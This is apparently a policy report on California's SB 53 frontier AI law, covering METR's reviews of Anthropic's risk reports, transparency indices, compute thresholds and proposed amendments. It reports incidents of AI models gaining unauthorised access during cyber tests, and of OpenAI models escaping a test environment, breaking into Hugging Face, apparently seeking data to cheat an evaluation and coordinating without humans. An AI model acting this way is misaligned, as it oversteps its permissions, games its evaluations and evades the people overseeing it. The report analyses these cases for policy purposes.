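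Several of these steps depend on tests of how a model behaves, and Anthropic lists ways these tests could mislead. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic's confidence also varies from step to step. If a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected, the company claims only that its controls would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

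Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

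Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

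These findings are consistent, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect, whatever its aims. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion without believing that the company has shown its models' aims to be good. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for low risk has to rest on its alignment and the company's controls, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence thin. So even if a transparency report would correctly summarise current risk as low, that is little evidence about the risk from the next model.

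METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, over a different danger. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low.

METR had much better access for the August edition, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

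METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR's word is more credible here because it had negotiated the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

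One comparison between the public and private texts has become public. The public report in August described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

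SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false, and whether it misled anyone is debatable. But only someone who had read both versions could have raised the question. The act's truthfulness rule is of limited use while only the company holds the evidence that would show a statement to be misleading.

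Preparing for an outside check can bring out new facts. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No statute required Anthropic to assemble the transcripts for METR, and without METR's involvement it might not have discovered the fourth incident.

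### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

METR studied one company in depth, while researchers at Stanford and several other universities compare disclosure across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a yearly index that scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about a flagship model. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

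Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 41, down 17 points from 2024 and only 4 points above the first edition in 2023. (A university news item gives the average as 40.) IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition and 10 points above the previous year's leader. The average of the other twelve companies works out to between 36 and 37.

Greater secrecy explains at most part of the fall. The researchers also added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These newcomers cannot account for the whole drop. If the other nine companies had averaged 58, the overall average for 2024, the newcomers would have needed to average about 3 to bring the overall average down to 41. Most of the decline must therefore come from the new and stricter indicators, less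 disclosure by the nine, or both, and the averages do not show how much each contributed.

The researchers published this edition in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for the act rather than evidence of its results. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) identifies training data and environmental impact as areas where companies are opaque and policy is urgently needed. SB 53 requires disclosure of neither, so a developer could comply fully without telling the public where its data came from or how much energy its training used.

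IBM scored 95 on the index before the act was in force, which is evidence that companies can be open without legal pressure. But twelve other companies had the same voluntary incentives and averaged less than half that score. The index measures only how much a developer discloses, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safety practices.

### Does disclosure work without verification?

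Supporters of SB 53 say that it produces evidence about risk and holds companies to their own promises, and that what the state learns will improve later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence. It argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

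Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes the opposite view in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI accepts the act as a good first step for California but points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also objects that the act sets no minimum standard and lets companies drop their promises easily. Under the act, a developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market must reduce it only if the developer promised to in its own framework.

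The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both draw on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency alone is insufficient and used the tobacco industry as their example of companies distorting public understanding. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, but they say the act already empowers government bodies to carry out the "verify" half of their formula. ARI's description is closer to the statute on that point, because the legislature removed independent audits from the bill before passing it. That left the state with company reports and the Attorney General's power to sue.

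The first year only partly supports the claim about evidence. Anthropic's report and METR's reviews gave lawmakers a lot of useful evidence, but both went beyond what the act requires, and a company under more commercial pressure could stop producing them without breaking the law. The public has not yet learned anything through the act's own channel for reporting incidents. Amodei lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the commercially costly things it has done for safety, and says the company argued for a stronger version. That may be true, but a law should not depend on the goodwill of the companies it regulates.

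The claim about promises has fared worse. In its first known test, the public learned that a company and its critics read a framework differently, and apparently nothing more. If Calvin is right about Anthropic's compliance framework, Anthropic, which supported the act, responded to it by writing a second, weaker set of commitments. A minimum standard would have left it less room to do so. ARI's worst case, a company announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks, has not come up in either dispute, and public embarrassment probably deters it. The more realistic danger is a framework whose commitments sound reasonable but that nobody can show a company has broken.

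Audits would address part of this. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could have seen OpenAI's unredacted test results and reported whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. But METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion about risk, which is a harder question. A company can follow its framework fully and still argue poorly that its model is safe, and an audit confined to compliance would not have to mention that. This is why ARI wants federal agencies to set standards as well as audits. Its template in state law was New York's original RAISE Act, which banned releasing models that pose unreasonable risks, but New York has since repealed that ban.

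Verification also needs people who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them, and few people meet both requirements. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The last move adds to the state's expertise, but the other two show how hard it will be for an inspector to keep staff.

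The third claim, that disclosure leads to better rules, has some early support. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's structure, and Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California's legislature is now considering a bill to place independent safety auditors inside AI companies. It is unclear how much of this is due to the act's disclosures, since the year's most alarming incidents became public without its reporting system. ARI adds that a state that passes hundreds of bills a year can correct a weak law quickly, while Congress may take years. A version of SB 53 that makes sense as an experiment in California could therefore do harm as a national standard if it overrode stricter state laws and was not updated.

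## Powerful models trained below the 10^26 threshold

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. Some accounts attribute this to the act's compute threshold and others to its definition of a reportable incident, and fixing one would not fix the other. In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which added to the case against the threshold.

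### Why California did not require a report

The models exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on one of OpenAI's own evaluations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models worked together through message boards, with no human involved. OpenAI announced the break-in itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered California's law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

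Pho paraphrases the state as saying that the intrusion "didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold". That could mean the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, or the harm that makes an event reportable. The word "reporting" and the text of the act both suggest it means harm.

Loss of control fits the intrusion best among the act's four kinds of critical safety incident, but it counts only if it causes injury or death, and nobody has reported either. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the rule as covering "injuries or damages", which is slightly too broad because property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe. The intrusion was far smaller than that, and it was not a theft of model weights.

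Deception is harder to rule out because it doesn't require an injury, only a trick that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Escaping from a test environment certainly subverts a control. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a trick on the developer, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the episode did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The models' apparent plan to cheat on an evaluation looks more like deception, and a lawyer could have used it to argue for a report, though without great confidence.

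All four categories also require a frontier model. If OpenAI's two models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 would not have required a report even if they had caused a death. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. He also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, which laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons. His claim that OpenAI's models fell below the threshold therefore looks like an inference.

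The definition of an incident is the better-supported explanation because it excludes a harmless loss of control regardless of the model's compute. Compute could still have been decisive if state officials took the deception argument seriously, but outsiders cannot check this without the training figures. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would bring more models under the act, but most escapes that injured nobody would still go unreported. If the legislature widened the definition but kept the threshold, an escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would still go unreported.

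Both gaps date from the amendments that narrowed SB 53 before it passed. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so it would have done no better at covering models trained with less compute.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement addresses the type of incident and the stage of development, not compute. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that such a rule could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford.

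The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, address both gaps. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments". It proposes wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, along with a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, but none of this is law yet.

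### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's remark about Hugging Face accompanied a disclosure about Anthropic's own models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI's similar release by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan and McCandlish also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer.

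机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, summarises Kaplan's reasoning. Training methods have improved so fast that this algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in ability. A developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would remain perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. But little of the compute used for experiments counts towards any one model's total.

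Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or give a training compute figure for any of them. Its statement concerns released models, while its charts include three unreleased ones, including the strongest model it uses internally. The compute used to train those three matters too, because SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use cover only frontier models.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so leaving out reinforcement learning does not explain the figures. It is less clear how the company treats the compute it uses to generate training data.

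"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement could hold even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, exceeded 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably stayed below it and Opus 5.0 possibly did. These are guesses, and his earlier ones show how hard it is to estimate training compute. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working back from what such models cost to run. If the series took less than 10^26, his estimate was too high by a factor of at least three. He now supposes a smaller model and about half as many chips. Anyone relying on his first estimate would have taken these models for frontier models under SB 53.

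### Why compute and ability came apart

Kaplan gives most of the credit to algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put AI systems from different years on a single scale of ability, even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Researchers can then compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

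At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years, or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months. A run of 10^26 operations two years from now would produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 with today's methods, so a legislature that leaves its threshold unchanged for two years has in effect raised it 36-fold, if its concern is ability.

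Dividing by six twice is a simplification because it assumes that the new methods work as well in a run 1/36 the size. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If the new methods work less well in the smaller run, the two-year figure will be higher than 2.8 × 10^24. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic also suggest that the compute needed to match the most powerful models falls more slowly. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods new in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 today would then still take about 10^26 operations, almost exactly the legal threshold.

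Reinforcement learning after pretraining has also weakened the link. The model attempts tasks, and its developer's software rewards successful attempts. This stage does not change pretraining loss, so comparing two models with the same loss but different abilities shows how much it can add. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported by 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

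| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four after pretraining, yet it scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

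The extra compute behind gains like these can be small. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimated that the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The article assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, add reinforcement learning in the same proportion and finish at no more than 9.9 × 10^25. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but the total would still be below its 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

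Powerful models may not remain below the threshold. When Epoch AI wrote, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than pretraining compute. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, it will add far more to the compute counted toward the legal threshold and could push some models back over it.

Models already in use can also do more when they are given tools and other models to work with, as well as extra working time. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools, with no further training. The Hugging Face intrusion may be another example, since two models that share what they find over message boards can probably do things that neither could do alone.

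Finally, developers can use a strong model to train a weaker one, as in distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute to train. Meta trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 partly on the outputs of a larger model called Behemoth. A larger model can also generate new training text, known as synthetic data. Either way, the small model benefits from the compute used to train the large one, but the law may count only the compute used to train the small one.

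### What counts as training compute

SB 53 counts compute used in later training as well as the original run, but it does not mention compute used to generate training data. President Biden's executive order did not count compute for data generation either, but the EU does, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, on data generated by a larger model. Training the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and generating the data took another 2 × 10^25. The compute used to generate the data is high relative to the compute used to train the smaller model, but the ratio was slightly higher for Microsoft's phi-4.

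| What the count includes | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training, the natural reading of SB 53 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Also the generation of its training data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Also the training of the larger model | 4.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The widest count comes closest to measuring what produced the model's ability, but it would classify every small model that learned from a large one as a frontier model, including those that can do little harm. The $5 million minimum in New York's original distillation clause was one way to avoid this. Epoch AI also mentions reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may spend heavily on training them, but the rules it surveyed don't count that spending.

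Failed runs also make it unclear how much compute to count. A developer might find a fault after 6 × 10^25 operations, go back to a copy saved at 4 × 10^25, and need another 5 × 10^25 to finish. The chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 would have contributed to the finished model. SB 53 counts the compute for "the original training run" but doesn't specify which of these totals that means. Counting only the useful operations fits the purpose of the threshold better, since discarded work adds nothing to the model's ability, but counting everything is easier to check from chip records.

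SB 53 also covers compute that a developer intends to use. A company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandoned it halfway therefore seems to have become a frontier developer on the day the run started, while a company that completed a planned run of 9 × 10^25 did not, even though it has a much better model.

In principle, the act deals fairly well with continual learning, in which a developer keeps training a model after release. Later training counts toward the threshold, and the total carries over from one version to the next. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 and receives an update of 10^24 every month would cross the threshold in the twenty-first month. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic already continue pretraining existing models and that Fable 5.2 is a longer-trained Fable 5.0. One difficulty is that a model might change very little in the month it crosses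 the threshold. Another is that a system that learns by saving notes, without any change to its parameters, may never add to the count.

Many small models working together raise a different problem, because SB 53 applies its compute threshold to each model separately, even if the developer sells them only as a team. Adding up their training compute would not help much, since a thousand copies of one model take no more compute to train than a single copy but can do far more work. What a team can do depends on how many models are running and for how long, which training compute does not measure.

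SB 53 counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 8-bit operation uses less precise numbers. Nesov notes that chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. If a developer used Rubin chips to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, the same chips running at 8 bits for the same time would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and the law would cover only the 8-bit run.

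Each of these choices gives a developer some room to finish just under the threshold. Kaplan makes a similar objection to using pretraining loss as a limit. As 机器之心 summarises it, a hard limit changes developers' incentives even if nobody cheats, and developers lose almost nothing by making loss look worse because customers do not pay for low loss. Compute is somewhat harder to manipulate, since less training usually means a weaker model. But a developer near the threshold could shift spending from training to synthetic data and lose little or nothing.

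The stricter a law's duties are, the more reason developers have to keep their training below its compute threshold. SB 53's duties are light, so a large laboratory would probably not redesign its training to avoid them. There is no sign that Anthropic held its models below 10^26 to escape regulation. IT之家 reports that the company supports a threshold of 10^25, even though it believes its training is more efficient than most other developers' and therefore expects that threshold to affect it more.

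### What a covered developer owes for its smaller models

One model above the threshold is enough for SB 53 to cover a company, so Anthropic's disclosure does not show that it falls outside the law. If Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos, Anthropic is covered. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already publish frameworks. But most of a covered company's duties apply only to its frontier models.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it extend to the company's models below 10^26? |
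|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | No, it must address frontier models |
| Transparency report at release | Every frontier developer | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | No |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Mostly not, because the act ties catastrophic risk to frontier models |
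| Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes |

SB 53's wording fairly clearly limits these duties to frontier models. The California Legislature's digest, for example, describes the internal-use summaries as covering risk from a developer's "internal use of its frontier models". So if most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of them, including some that were among the best in the world when they came out. Anthropic could lawfully have withheld whatever it published about the models below the threshold.

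In time this could leave SB 53 covering a leading company but not its strongest models. Suppose a large laboratory trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, has since retired it, and now uses better methods to build stronger models with 5 × 10^25. The laboratory seems to remain a frontier developer, so it must keep a framework on its website. But that framework need only address the retired model, and the company does not have to produce transparency or incident reports for the models it now sells. If one of these newer models escaped and killed someone, the act would not require the company to tell the state. A rival founded in 2026 that used the better methods from the start and built equally strong models would have no duties under the act.

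## Proposals to lower the threshold to 10^25

SB 53 places almost no duties on a laboratory for a model built with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the model is one of the world's best. The laboratory would have duties for that model if the threshold were 10^25. Anthropic proposed that threshold for a federal law in June 2026, and California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would write it into SB 53. Neither proposal is law, and they use different tests of company size, so they would treat small companies very differently.

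### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends covering only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike SB 53, the framework has no lighter tier for smaller companies. A startup with $40 million in revenue, $300 million in research spending and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has basic duties in California today, but would have none under Anthropic's test.

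Anthropic says the compute test reflects its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but it shows no calculation. It adds the revenue and spending conditions to limit the law to very large developers. Because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, it wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capability. The case for a lower number grew stronger in December, when the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

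The duties go well beyond SB 53's. A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review. Penalties would scale with global revenue. Developers would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights, even if it hurt no one. But loss of control would still count as an incident only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this framework either, even with its models above the threshold.

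### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 figure after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He predicted on 17 October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post partly quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than big laboratories would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

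The hundredfold gap between a 10^25 threshold and frontier models is doubtful. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they exceed that threshold by less than a factor of ten. The gap may be wider for the largest models, but a law that raised its threshold to keep pace with them would miss other models of similar ability.

Sacks has a stronger point about startups, at least if compute is the only test. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million in chip rental, which plenty of startups can afford, and chips have been getting cheaper. Anthropic's June framework addresses this with its size condition. A startup that spends $50 million a year on research and has few customers would fall far below it.

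The framework would still reach some established companies that are far from the frontier. For example, a software company that earns $600 million a year from AI features and spends $10 million training its own model, using about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, would have the same duties as OpenAI. More such companies would qualify as AI revenue grows, because Anthropic proposes adjusting the $500 million figure only for inflation. But most companies have no reason to train a large model from scratch, so it is an exaggeration to say the framework would cover "most of Silicon Valley."

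However, Sacks was criticising the October draft, and it is unclear whether that draft keeps the June exemption. If it does, his complaint about startups mostly fails. Otherwise he is right, and Anthropic could meet the objection by restoring two lines from its own framework.

An exemption also has a drawback if the federal law overrides state ones. The October draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Combined with the June size test, it could free a small frontier developer from its duties in California without giving it any federal ones. In its June framework, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless Congress first enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. After the leak, the company said that the draft's preemption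 wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### AB 1 and the recommendations behind it

California reached the same compute figure through a different process. In September 2026 Governor Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

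The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards, emergency shutdown powers, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

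The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of AI companies. AVERI agrees with the report that heavy investment in AI research should qualify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could then no longer stay in SB 53's lighter tier. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would move quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

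AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would amend SB 53 to lower its compute threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text. Like SB 53, the bill has two tiers. It would define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

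The bill adds several duties and powers:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.
- The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would widen to include losses of control like those of summer 2026.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
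- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

Having the state assign evaluators matters because a company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that the November report had left open who would select and pay the verifiers. AB 1 settles who selects them. Anthropic's October draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock warned that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

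AB 1 would close both gaps that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. A developer would have to report a similar escape even if nobody was hurt, and even if the model took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

The four invented firms show how the proposals differ from current law.

| Firm | SB 53 now | Anthropic's June framework | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $20 billion in revenue, model of 3 × 10^26 operations | All duties | Covered, if it earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | All duties |
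| B: $20 billion in revenue, largest model 8 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered, on the same condition | At least the basic duties, probably all |
| C: $40 million in revenue, $1.2 billion in research spending, model of 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered | All duties |
| D: adapts another company's model of 2 × 10^26, using 10^22 operations | Probably none | None, unless D is itself a very large company | Probably none |

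Firm B is the only firm that AB 1 would newly cover. Its 8 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $56 million at Heim and Koessler's price, and salaries and experiments would probably take its yearly spending past $100 million. Firm C is already a frontier developer but would move up to the heavier tier, because that tier is based on spending rather than sales.

The lower threshold would not settle firm D's position and could make the uncertainty worse. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's wording, a court could still decide that the original developer's compute counts towards D's total. On that reading, anyone who adapts an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer, and far more open models exceed 10^25 than 10^26. The legislature could fix this by stating that a developer who modifies someone else's model counts only its own compute.

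Sacks's objection applies more strongly to AB 1 than to Anthropic's framework. A startup that spends $20 million in total and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier developer, since the basic tier appears to have no minimum size. Reporting would cost it little unless it had an incident, but the risk assessments could take a noticeable share of its budget if they apply to it. Bauer-Kahan's summary limits the evaluators to large developers but describes the assessments as a duty of developers generally. A short standard test for small developers would reduce the cost without letting them ignore a dangerous result.

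Mowshowitz supports AB 1, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems. Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is a co-sponsor and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, so the bill starts with more backing than most. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If the bill passes that year, it would ordinarily not take effect until January 2028.

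Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 should take about 10^25 by January 2027, so AB 1's threshold would roughly restore the level of ability at which SB 53 originally applied. By January 2028, the same ability would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the new threshold. Even if the true rate is somewhat slower, a single reduction would restore the original level only temporarily.

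### The federal bills

None of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has no revenue floor for its basic duties, so having no sales does not exempt a laboratory from them.

The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's December survey of the three bills, each would let the government block dangerous models. Published commentary on the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft has focused much more on these powers than on which developers would be subject to them.

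Lowering a threshold to 10^25 is a much bigger decision in a licensing law than in a disclosure law, because a mistake in the coverage test does more harm when the duties are heavy. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer publishes an unnecessary document, whereas the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for permission to sell the model. A dangerous model that fell outside the MONITOR Act would not go through the one check designed to stop its release.

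### How many models would the law cover?

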